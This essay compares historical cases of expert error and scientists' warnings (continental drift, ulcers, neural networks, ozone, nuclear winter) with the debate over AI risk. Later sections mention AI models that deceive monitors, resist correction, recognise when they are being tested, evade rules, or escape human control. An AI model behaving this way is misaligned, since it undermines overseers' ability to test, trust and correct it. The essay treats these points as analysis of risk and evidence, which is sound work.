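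The geologists' own numbers for the age of the Earth don't support a story of arrogant physicists and wise geologists. The case also fits poorly with the idea that science corrects itself by finding its mistakes, because the profession dropped Kelvin's answer while misunderstanding what was wrong with it.

### Stomach ulcers

Almost every part of the popular story about ulcers needs correcting. In that story, doctors clung to the belief that stress and acid cause ulcers until a young Australian drank a beaker of bacteria and proved them wrong.

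By the early 1980s, doctors usually attributed ulcers to excess stomach acid, and they had good evidence. People with more acid were more likely to have ulcers. According to the medical website Science-Based Medicine, treatments that reduced acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. Doctors also thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in for long. However, the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, which did not fit the acid explanation well.

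The pathologist Robin Warren saw spiral bacteria in a stomach sample in Perth in 1979, and Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined him two years later. They examined 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had an ulcer of the duodenum, just below the stomach. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, reports that an Australian conference rejected Marshall's paper in 1983 but accepted 59 of 67 submissions. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published the study in 1984.

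A correlation in 100 patients could not show that the bacteria caused ulcers, since they might thrive in a stomach that was already damaged. Marshall tried to infect pigs and failed. In July 1984, according to the Lasker Foundation, he swallowed a culture of the bacteria. About a week later he was vomiting, and a biopsy showed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. The gastritis cleared up on its own and he never developed an ulcer, though most people who carry the bacteria never do. His experiment was therefore good evidence that the bacteria caused gastritis in one person, but it left open whether they cause ulcers.

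Controlled trials settled the dispute over whether bacteria cause ulcers. Marshall, Warren and their colleagues treated 100 ulcer patients with different combinations of drugs and published the results in 1988. Within a year of treatment, ulcers had returned in 84% of the patients who still had the bacteria and in 21% of those who didn't. Critics pointed out that the treatment included bismuth, which might have healed the stomach by some means other than killing the bacteria. So an Austrian group left the bismuth out, and in 1993 reported that ulcers returned in 2% of patients who took antibiotics with an acid-reducing drug and 85% of those who took the acid-reducing drug alone. In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

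Official acceptance came eleven years after the first report, and much of that time was taken up by trials that had to follow patients for a year or more. Many specialists were scornful at first. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptics, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot". But several sceptics tested the idea. One of them, a cancer researcher who thought it "totally crazy", set out to disprove it and ended up agreeing. Bacteriologists, who had no theory of ulcers to defend, accepted the new bacterium quickly. The old view, which blamed acid, wasn't entirely wrong. In a Dutch study, bismuth and antibiotics cured 83% of patients, and adding a drug that reduces acid raised this to 98%.

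### Neural networks

The last case comes from AI research. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early one, the Perceptron, around 1960. Most leading AI researchers preferred the symbolic approach, in which programmers write explicit rules for reasoning.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that a network with a single layer of learning units cannot compute "exclusive or", which is yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Such a network in effect draws one straight line between the yes cases and the no cases. If the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, the two yes cases are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. A network with an extra layer can solve the problem, but there was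 no widely known way to train one at the time.

The proof was correct, but many people took it to show much more than it did. Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons Spike Back*, describe how funding for neural networks dried up and the remaining work moved outside AI. Funders had already favoured the rival approach, symbolic AI. Between 1964 and 1974, a small group of its supporters at three universities received 75% of what two large American military funders spent on AI research. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the official story, that neural networks had been shown to be hopeless, helped to justify this division of funding, and that researchers rewrote the story after neural networks returned.

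Neural networks became popular again in the late 1980s, when researchers popularised a method of training several layers at once. Yann LeCun used it to read handwritten postcodes. Interest declined a second time from about 1995 to 2007. Journals and conferences rejected papers on neural networks, and a rival method worked better on the small collections of data then available. The rival method was also mathematically guaranteed to find the best solution, whereas a neural network might get stuck on a poor one. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that only five laboratories in the world knew how to make the networks work. Geoffrey Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio led the small group that kept working on them.

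In October 2012 Hinton and two students entered a contest to label photographs from a huge collection called ImageNet. Their network's error rate was about 15%, and the next-best team's was about 26%. Researchers in vision, speech and translation switched to neural networks over the next few years.

The majority were right about what worked in 1995, but wrong to infer a permanent limit from results that depended on the data and computers of the time. LeCun's postcode network learned from fewer than 10,000 images, while the 2012 contest supplied 1.2 million, and by then graphics chips had made training up to 70 times faster. LeCun had told the sceptics in 1995 that there wasn't enough data, but this would have sounded like an excuse, because most people who said it would have been making one.

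### Forgotten dissenters

These four stories are famous because most experts were wrong. Suppose experts agree on 10,000 questions. They are wrong on 100 of them if their accuracy is 99%, and on 4,000 if it is only 60%. A lecturer could find four good examples in either case. In the terms of the earlier calculations, the examples therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and they hardly help to show which accuracy figure is closer to the truth.

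People are more likely to remember dissenters who turned out to be right. Wegener is famous, but most of the contributors to the 1931 book against Einstein are forgotten or remembered only for being wrong. Thousands of other dissenters left no trace. To judge how often a lone dissenter is right, a reader would have to count them too.

John Lykoudis, a Greek family doctor, correctly concluded in 1958 that an infection caused ulcers, decades before most experts did. He began treating patients with a mixture of antibiotics, and said he had treated 30,000 people with almost perfect results. An American medical journal rejected his paper in 1966, the Greek authorities refused to approve his pill, and a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren began working together.

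He was probably right, but Science-Based Medicine points out that he closely resembled a crank. He relied on grateful patients, kept no usable record of results and could not say which microbe he was killing. The article compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with pancreatic enzymes and other unorthodox methods. Gonzalez also offered testimonials, treated some patients for free, got into trouble with regulators and begged for a fair test. His regimen was eventually tested, and in results published in 2009, patients with pancreatic cancer who chose it lived for a median of 4.3 months, compared with 14 months for those who chose chemotherapy.

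An outsider who believed every persecuted doctor would have been right about Lykoudis but dangerously wrong about Gonzalez. In 1967 Lykoudis sensibly asked the Greek health minister for a trial in which 50 patients would receive his pill and 50 the usual treatment. A small chance that he was right was enough to justify a cheap trial but not taking the pill.

The list of failures can also make experts look more reliable than they are, because it omits mistakes that nobody has discovered yet. In 1950, it would have omitted the rejection of continental drift. A fair test would be to choose claims that experts agreed on in, say, 1950, without regard to what happened later, and count how many are still accepted.

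### How often tested medical practices fail

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) comes closer to such a count, for medicine. It reviewed every original article published in one leading medical journal between 2001 and 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40%), the practice turned out to be no better than a lesser treatment, a result the paper calls a reversal. Another 138 (38%) confirmed the practice, and 79 were inconclusive. Reversals were therefore a slight majority of the tests with a clear result.

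Doctors' habits evidently deserve less trust than most patients give them. But the 40% figure doesn't measure how often scientific consensus is false, mainly because researchers don't choose practices to test at random. Trials are expensive, so researchers run them on practices they already doubt, not on ones like setting broken legs.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose doctors use 1,000 established practices, of which 100 are useless. Researchers can partly tell which ones are weak, so they test 40 of the 100 useless practices but only 60 of the 900 sound ones. Then 40% of the tests end in a reversal, although only 10% of the practices are useless. In a journal that prefers surprising results, the share of reversals would be even higher.

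An established practice also differs from a consensus about a fact. Doctors may adopt an operation because it seems reasonable and a respected hospital uses it, while admitting that nobody has tested it properly. A reversal means only that the practice did no better than something simpler in one trial, whose result could be wrong.

The study is still useful for judging warnings about AI, as long as it is compared with expert agreement that hasn't been tested by experiment. Experts are confident that doubling a network's training data will usually improve it because they have seen this in many trials. Their agreement on how an AI system would behave once it could escape human control is more like agreement on an untested medical practice, which seems plausible to people who know the field but hasn't been through the experiment that would expose a mistake.

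### What past mistakes do to an estimate

A reader who learns that experts have often been wrong should trust them less, but that history doesn't show which alternative to believe. In 1899, a reader who doubted the geologists' estimate that the Earth was 100 million years old could have turned to Kelvin's 20 million, Perry's 2 billion, or Archbishop Ussher's calculation from the Bible that God created the world in 4004 BC. Geologists' past mistakes gave no reason to prefer any of these. Perry's argument about heat was a reason to prefer his estimate, and it would have been just as good if geologists had never been wrong before.

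In the debate about AI, people usually bring up past errors as a reason to worry less. The arithmetic often goes the other way. Suppose surveys of experts put the risk of disaster at 5%, and a reader thinks there is one chance in five that the experts are badly wrong. Suppose also that they could as easily be wrong in either direction, so that the true figure would be either 0% or 50%. The reader's own estimate is then

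0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 0% + 0.1 × 50% = 9%.

Distrust of the experts has nearly doubled the estimate, because a risk of 5% can fall by at most five points but can rise by far more. To end up below 5%, the reader would have to believe that a bad overestimate is more than nine times as likely as a bad underestimate. There may be reasons to believe that, such as worried people being more likely to enter the field, but those reasons come from facts about AI researchers, not from Wegener's case.

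The same doubt applies to LeCun and other experts who think the danger is small. Continental drift is an odd case for them to cite in their own defence, because the American geologists' mistake was to dismiss a claim as far-fetched. Early critics of Marshall and Warren made the same mistake. It would be unfair to give these cases too much weight, because dismissing far-fetched claims is usually right, and people rarely write about the correct dismissals.

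### Whether the AI debate resembles these cases

Surveys show that the field is divided about AI risk, so concern about it can't at present be a mistaken consensus. A closer comparison may be a local majority, like the American geologists of the 1920s, most of whom rejected continental drift. If most people at a few AI companies share a fear that colleagues elsewhere don't, they may have seen something the others haven't or learned to think alike.

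Kelvin's case could serve sceptics better than Wegener's. Kelvin reasoned correctly from a simple model but made one wrong assumption about a part of the Earth that nobody could observe. Some arguments for AI catastrophe similarly depend heavily on one untested claim about how almost any very capable system would behave. But the reassuring arguments also depend on untested assumptions, for instance that the early failures will be small enough to learn from. Readers can guard against Kelvin's mistake by looking for critics like Perry, who accept the rest of an argument and say exactly which assumption they reject and why.

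Hinton and Bengio were dissenters who proved right about neural networks, and their supporters sometimes treat this as a reason to believe their warnings about AI. But they were right about whether a technique would work. LeCun, who disagrees with them about the danger, was right about the technique too, so neither that success nor the prize the three shared shows whose view of the danger is correct. Persistence is also a poor sign of being right, since Lenard persisted in opposing Einstein's theory of relativity and was wrong. And researchers who advise governments and whose former students run laboratories are no longer outsiders in any useful sense.

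Evidence that their opponents could check vindicated the dissenters in these cases. The magnetic stripes on the sea floor, the ulcers that didn't come back and the ImageNet score persuaded people who didn't want to change their minds. Researchers can test parts of the case for AI risk in a similar way, such as whether models deceive the people who monitor them or resist correction. But a model that passes every test might still behave differently when it is more capable, so the results can't settle whether AI would cause human extinction as conclusively as the stripes settled whether continents drift.

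Waiting also did fairly little harm in these disputes. Ulcer patients suffered some years longer than necessary, but nobody was worse off because geologists were slow to accept continental drift or because neural networks had to wait for better chips. If the warnings about AI are correct, the decisive evidence could arrive too late to act on. In that respect, they are more like earlier warnings in which scientists asked governments to act against a danger before anyone could be sure it was real.

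## Earlier warnings by scientists about dangers

The AI statements warn of a harm, so four earlier warnings about dangers may be a better comparison than disputes over theories.

| Warning | People behind it | What they feared | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 11 signatories | new germs escaping from laboratories | a fair question, but a much smaller danger than feared |
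| Ozone layer, 1974 | 2 authors | common industrial gases destroying ozone | correct |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | 5 authors | smoke from burning cities blocking sunlight | plausible for a large war, size disputed |
| Population and resources, 1968 and 1992 | Paul Ehrlich, then about 1,700 signatories | famine, scarcity and ecological collapse | famine forecasts badly wrong, some environmental ones right |

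### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. They usually put the combined, or recombinant, DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies it whenever it divides. But *E. coli* lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A laboratory strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might therefore escape and spread them.

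In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins, and the second would insert DNA from animal viruses. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). Four of the 11 signatories had done experiments that the letter cited as examples of the new technique.

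Many scientists protested the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. The 2023 pause letter had more than 2,700 times as many signatories as the call from Berg's group, but no leading AI company paused. Berg's group asked for something its members could do themselves, in a small field that depended mostly on public grants.

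In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with rules. Researchers could do most experiments if they took precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as working in sealed laboratories and using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines the next year. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, describes the Asilomar rules as the model for those still in use.

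Researchers then tested the fear directly. Volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which soon disappeared from their guts. In 1979 American scientists reported that they had put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and given the bacteria to mice. The mice hardly ever became infected, although tiny amounts of the virus itself would infect them. The authorities had begun relaxing the rules in 1978, and within a few years most routine experiments were exempt. No known epidemic has come from a recombinant organism.

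James Watson, one of the 11, soon regretted signing. But the letter had claimed only that the danger was possible and should be investigated before the experiments went ahead. This is the weak conclusion of the counting argument, and it was reasonable given the evidence in 1974, even though the danger turned out to be small.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are neither flammable nor poisonous, which made them ideal for refrigerators and spray cans. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* puts sales of CFC-powered aerosol cans at 2.3 billion in 1968. According to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air and wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard". He reasoned that they hardly reacted with anything.

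The following year two chemists at the University of California worked out why this stability was dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), warned that this chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that protects life from most of the Sun's ultraviolet light. It does so in two steps:

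Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had independently identified the same chlorine reactions while studying rocket exhaust, a kind of agreement that a list of signatures rarely provides.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, replied that the theory was unproven and that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. It promised to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. DuPont was right that nobody had observed a loss, since the loss predicted for the 1970s was too small to distinguish from natural variation. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978 anyway, but other uses continued.

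For a time the science seemed to be moving in DuPont's favour. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in its 1976 report, 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. Someone following these reports would have been least worried in 1984.

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the surface of polar ice clouds that turn chlorine into its destructive form. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause but hadn't foreseen where the worst damage would occur. In 1987 a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO) exactly where ozone was low. That pattern was very hard to explain by unusual winds alone.

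Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, that September, while the flights were still under way. The following March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Later amendments to the protocol turned the limits into a phase-out. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) now says the protocol is widely regarded as the most successful environmental treaty ever. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a 2022 assessment's projection that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world.

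### Nuclear winter

Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), the five scientists who named nuclear winter, used models they had built to study volcanic eruptions. In *Nuclear winter*, they calculated that smoke and dust from a war of several thousand megatons could block most sunlight and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons dropped on major cities might keep the land below freezing for months.

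The astronomer Carl Sagan was the best known of the five. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) proposed cutting the world's arsenals to a small percentage of their size, so that no war could cause such a catastrophe. He made the case to the public before the scientific paper appeared in December, and critics accused him of putting publicity first.

They also had technical objections. The original model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it had no winds and no oceans to warm the continents. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) adds that the model did not accurately represent how rain washes smoke out of the air. Sagan had written that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986) used that sentence against him and declared the theory dead.

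That was premature. A much-cited 1986 reappraisal by two climate scientists found milder effects but, as Skeptoid points out, did not dismiss the idea. In 1990 the original authors reported in *Climate and Smoke* that their predictions had hardly changed, because corrections in opposite directions had largely cancelled out. They were assessing their own work, but Scouras and colleagues also find that most studies of the period still predicted significant global effects, though many predicted less drastic ones than the first study.

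Real fires have tested parts of the nuclear winter theory. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, and Sagan warned that the smoke could damage harvests in Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so, and rain soon removed it. Large forest fires in 2017 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it higher, as the theory predicts. Smoke from a burning city might behave in either way, depending on how much there is to burn and whether separate fires merge into a firestorm.

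Those two uncertainties explain most of the current disagreement. Two American teams used the same climate model to simulate the same war between India and Pakistan. In 2014 one team found that the world would cool by 1.1°C in the first year and by 1.6°C at worst. In 2018 the other, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, found no nuclear winter, because far less soot reached the upper atmosphere in its simulation. A third team, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, later found a larger effect than the Los Alamos team had, but one that ended sooner than in the 2014 study.

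Many other papers assume that the soot reaches the upper atmosphere. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) starts with 5 million tonnes of it there after a regional war and calculates thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer. This estimate is useful if the assumption is correct, but it isn't evidence for the assumption.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have usually predicted severe cooling, while those at laboratories that design nuclear weapons have tended to doubt it. Ross thinks that interests have shaped judgements on both sides, though he is more critical of the weapons laboratories. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) mostly declined to say which studies were more credible. It found that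 researchers had not tested their models thoroughly enough, and that plausible wars today involve far fewer warheads than the wars in the 1983 study. A United Nations panel will report in 2027.

It is also unclear whether anyone acted on the warning about nuclear winter. The US and Soviet arsenals later shrank enormously, but Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the warning was a significant reason. Politicians mostly used it to support what they already wanted. President Reagan cited it to argue for missile defence, and Soviet officials cited it to argue for their own arms control proposals.

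### Population and resources

Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist who was first author on a companion paper about the biological effects of nuclear war, was already famous for predicting mass famine. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines killed millions of people in that decade, notably in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but not hundreds of millions, and the world's death rate fell. Since 1968, the population has grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, and food per person has risen. New varieties of wheat and rice, fertiliser and irrigation account for much of the increase in food.

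The economist Julian Simon thought that scarcity prompts people to find new supplies and substitutes, so raw materials become cheaper in the long run. In 1980 he and Ehrlich bet on the price of $1,000 worth of five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the price rose faster than inflation over ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it rose more slowly or fell, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by about 800 million in that time, but the price of the metals, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

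Simon was also lucky. Metal prices swing with recessions and the opening of new mines. Researchers who later reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The price of tin also does not measure the state of fisheries or forests. But the bet had a fixed date and a measure that both men accepted in advance, and few warnings have either.

In 1992 the physicist Henry Kendall wrote a broader warning, *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, which said that human beings and nature were "on a collision course". It had over 1,700 signatories from 71 countries, including 104 Nobel laureates. The organisers wrote to every living Nobel laureate in the sciences, and a majority signed, so for that group, unusually, it is known who was asked. A magazine that reprinted the text, crediting it to the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the press had taken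 little notice.

| Claim in the 1992 warning | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Loss of ozone threatens life with ultraviolet light | well founded, and governments acted |
| The sea catch is at or above its sustainable limit | the catch has hardly grown since the 1990s |
| Greenhouse gases "may alter climate", to an uncertain degree | about 1°C of warming since 1980 |
| World population will reach at least 12.4 billion, perhaps 14 billion | the UN now expects a peak of about 10.3 billion |
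| A third of all species may be lost by 2100 | too early to tell |
| "One or a few decades" remain to avert the threats | too vague to check |

The same people endorsed every claim, so their number and fame can't explain why some claims proved more accurate than others. The population figures came from the World Bank and the United Nations, and very few signatories were demographers. The signatories were most hesitant about global warming, which has turned out to be one of their best-founded concerns.

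The publisher now calls parts of the text "deeply problematic". This is mainly a moral objection to blaming population growth instead of consumption by the rich, not an admission that the forecast was too high.

Ripple, Wolf and colleagues (2017) published a second notice with 15,364 signatories, nine times as many as the first. The University of Gothenburg's *Close to 20,000 scientists now signed the second warning to humanity* reports that they re-examined the data on each subject and found discouraging trends in most areas. This comparison with the data would have been just as informative if it had only one author.

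### Names and accuracy in the four cases

Of the four warnings, the one about ozone had the fewest people behind it and has proved the most accurate. This doesn't show that shorter lists are more reliable. Four warnings can be ranked by accuracy in 24 orders, so even a perfect match between shorter lists and greater accuracy would occur by chance one time in 24.

Four cases cannot show how often scientists' warnings are right. If one of the four counts as a clear success, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from below 1% to about 80%. Even that calculation assumes a random sample of warnings, and these four are not random because they are famous cases.

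The cases show that informed people changed their minds in response to measurements and experiments. In the ozone dispute, chemists measured a reaction in the laboratory and then detected it in the atmosphere. Fear of recombinant DNA faded after researchers tried to infect mice and failed. Nuclear winter is still in dispute after more than forty years because the decisive step is how much soot a burning modern city would send into the stratosphere, which nobody has measured and more signatures would not reveal.

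### Scoring a warning that people heeded

If people act on a warning and no disaster follows, the warning may have been mistaken or the action may have worked. Suppose an observer thinks a danger has a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, disaster follows 90% of the time when nobody acts, but only 10% of the time when people take effective precautions. If it isn't real, disaster never follows. When nobody has acted and no disaster has followed, the observer should lower the estimate from 50% to 9%. When people have taken the precautions and no disaster has followed, the observer should lower it only to 47%.

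A bad warning is easy to defend, since its author can always say that people heeded it. Ehrlich's supporters have sometimes argued that his book helped prevent the famines it predicted. But he had said that no programme started in 1968 could prevent them, so their absence counts against his forecast whatever anyone did. India had also begun importing the new wheat seed before the book came out.

A better defence is to show that the precaution reduced the cause of the danger, and that the cause would otherwise have done the harm. Atmospheric scientists can show both for ozone. They have measured the decline in ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 2009 a team simulated a world without controls on CFCs, in which two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

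The simulation matters because raw observations of the ozone hole can wrongly suggest that the treaty has failed. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that helps to measure it, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica. The hole averaged 25 million square kilometres at the peak of the season, and scientists estimate that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

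The warnings about recombinant DNA were tested when strict containment was relaxed in stages. If containment had been all that prevented an epidemic, relaxing it should have led to trouble, and it didn't. The warning about nuclear winter can't be judged right or wrong, because there has been no nuclear war. The absence of war doesn't show that the warning worked either, since the leaders of nuclear powers had plenty of other reasons to avoid one.

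The AI statements will raise the same difficulty. The pause letter was not heeded, but it gave no date for the harm it warned of, so the absence of a catastrophe since 2023 is only slight evidence against it. The October 2026 call for an oversight body predicted far more damaging incidents unless developers made immediate changes. Scoring that forecast fairly in a few years will require a record of which changes the developers made, and when.

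### Three differences from AI

| Case | Did the warners build it? | Could anyone test the mechanism early? | Could people undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | several did | yes, with weakened bacteria and mice | perhaps not, if a germ had spread |
| Ozone layer | no | partly, in the laboratory | yes, but over decades |
| Nuclear winter | no | only in pieces | no |
| Population and resources | no | some forecasts, within a decade or two | some damage, but not extinctions |
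| AI | many did | partly | a faulty model, usually; loss of control, perhaps not |

The people who built a technology were not consistently better judges of its dangers. DuPont knew more than anyone about making CFCs, but an outsider who trusted the company would have been wrong about ozone for more than a decade. The biologists who signed the Berg letter knew their technique firsthand, and their giving up experiments of their own is good evidence that they were sincere, but they overestimated the danger. The people building AI disagree about its dangers, so a rule of trusting the builders wouldn't settle the question even if it had worked before.

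AI researchers can test their fears more easily than the scientists who worked on nuclear winter. They can copy a model and run it thousands of times in a simulated company or computer network, whereas nobody can burn a city to measure its smoke. The closest precedent is Asilomar, whose rules about sealed laboratories resemble the October 2026 letter's request to keep risky models off outside networks. But while bacteria behave the same way whether or not anyone is studying them, AI models can sometimes detect that they are in a test, as Jacob Coxon said. Good behaviour in a sealed environment is therefore weaker evidence about AI models than the healthy mice were about *E. coli*.

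CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer kept thinning for years after governments had agreed to act. But the damage was gradual, and instruments could detect it long before it threatened most people's lives. If AI does harm gradually, through a series of worsening accidents, governments will have time to respond to the early ones. A company can withdraw a faulty model within hours if it still controls every copy.

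## How far an outsider should defer

Someone who cannot check the arguments about AI has to defer to people who can, which means believing something because experts believe it, without judging the reasons. An outsider who deferred to American geologists about continental drift in 1930 would have been wrong, while one who deferred to physicists about relativity would have been right. Outsiders could not have worked out whether either theory was true, but they could have learned something from how each group had come to agree.

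### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Experts may agree because they know the answer, but Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) describes three other possible explanations. The experts may be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Misleading evidence or a common prejudice may have led them all to the same mistake. Or they may have decided to present a united front, as leading American geneticists did in 1956 when they issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. The geneticists feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

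Miller, a philosopher of science, argues that knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when three conditions hold together:

1. The experts share standards of evidence and agree on what they are agreeing about.
2. Several different kinds of evidence all appear to support the conclusion.
3. The experts are socially diverse, for example in their backgrounds, employers and sources of money.

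The first condition excludes agreement that is only verbal. A 1994 United Nations conference in Cairo reached a consensus on population policy but left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different interpretations.

Miller uses a thought experiment to argue that the third condition is needed even when the second holds. Every study of passive smoking finds it harmless, from statistics on patients to chemical analysis of the smoke. Then a reader learns that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The evidence is as varied as before, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

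Even a varied group can go wrong if different biases happen to favour the same answer. Miller's example is the old theory of ulcers, which two independent influences favoured. A prominent scientist's 1954 study had seemed to rule out bacteria, and drug companies earned more from medicines that patients took for years than they would have from one course of antibiotics.

A few dissenters, however famous, don't prevent a consensus. Suppose each of 100 scientists independently has a 95% chance of accepting a theory. The chance that all 100 accept it is only 0.6%, but the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%.

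Naomi Oreskes, the historian who studied the rejection of continental drift, argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that no single scientific method guarantees the truth. In her view, scientific claims deserve trust when specialists have examined them critically and their proponents have answered the objections, and a diverse community is more likely to raise the right objections. One of her examples is the Harvard doctor Edward Clarke, who claimed in 1873 that higher education damaged women's reproductive health. He argued that the body has a limited supply of energy, and described seven patients. Mary Putnam Jacobi, one of the few women in American medicine, collected information from 268 women and found little to support such fears.

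A list of signatories doesn't show whether anyone has gone through Oreskes's process. The Center for AI Safety presented its one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk as a way to "open up discussion", which is where that process would begin.

### The 97% figure for climate papers

Counting papers instead of people is one way to look for a vetted consensus, because a paper has to give reasons and reviewers can reject it. The best-known count is *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), by John Cook and colleagues. They searched a database for papers on "global warming" or "global climate change" published between 1991 and 2011. Volunteers read 11,944 abstracts and recorded whether each endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming.

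| Position in the abstract | Abstracts | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses human-caused warming | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| Rejects it | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% | – |

The main criticism is that the 97% figure leaves out the two-thirds of papers whose abstracts took no position. Cook and colleagues replied that scientists rarely use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept, just as astronomers don't announce that the Earth orbits the Sun. They had also asked scientists to rate their own papers in full. About 1,200 scientists rated 2,142 papers, and the share with no position fell to 35.5%. Of the rest, 97.2% endorsed human-caused warming. Only 14% of the scientists contacted took part, but the close match between the two results suggests that the volunteers who rated the abstracts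 had not distorted the figure much.

Another criticism concerns what the papers endorsed. David Legates and colleagues, who were sceptical of the consensus, found only 41 abstracts that explicitly attributed most of the warming since 1950 to humans. In 2016 Cook and the leaders of several similar studies reported that between 90% and 100% of publishing climate scientists accepted human-caused warming, depending on the question and the sample. That makes the consensus hard to doubt, but it concerns the cause of warming, and the 97% figure doesn't measure how much damage the warming will do.

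The same method would work badly for AI. Climate papers leave out the cause of warming mostly because the question is settled, but most AI papers leave out catastrophe because they are about something else, such as making a model faster. Limiting the search to papers on AI catastrophe would mostly select researchers who already thought the danger worth studying.

### AI risk under the same conditions

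AI does have something closer to a literature review in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second report in its series, published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Contributing to it is quite unlike signing an open letter, because the report recommends no specific policies and its text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor.

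Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion "varies greatly" on the most serious danger, that people permanently lose control of AI systems. Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to Bengio and colleagues, such a loss of control would require systems that are able to escape control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity.

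This breakdown helps to locate a disagreement. Suppose two experts both see an 80% chance that AI systems will become capable enough, and an 80% chance that companies will then give them the necessary access. If one sees a 50% chance that such systems would turn against their operators and the other sees a 2% chance, their overall estimates are 32% and 1.3%. They agree on the first two estimates and can focus their research on the third.

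Expert agreement also depends on the exact claim.

| Claim | Agreement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI models sometimes evade rules or recognise tests | broad | experiments by several groups, disclosed incidents |
| Nobody can yet guarantee control of highly autonomous AI | fairly broad | failures of existing safeguards, lack of a proven method |
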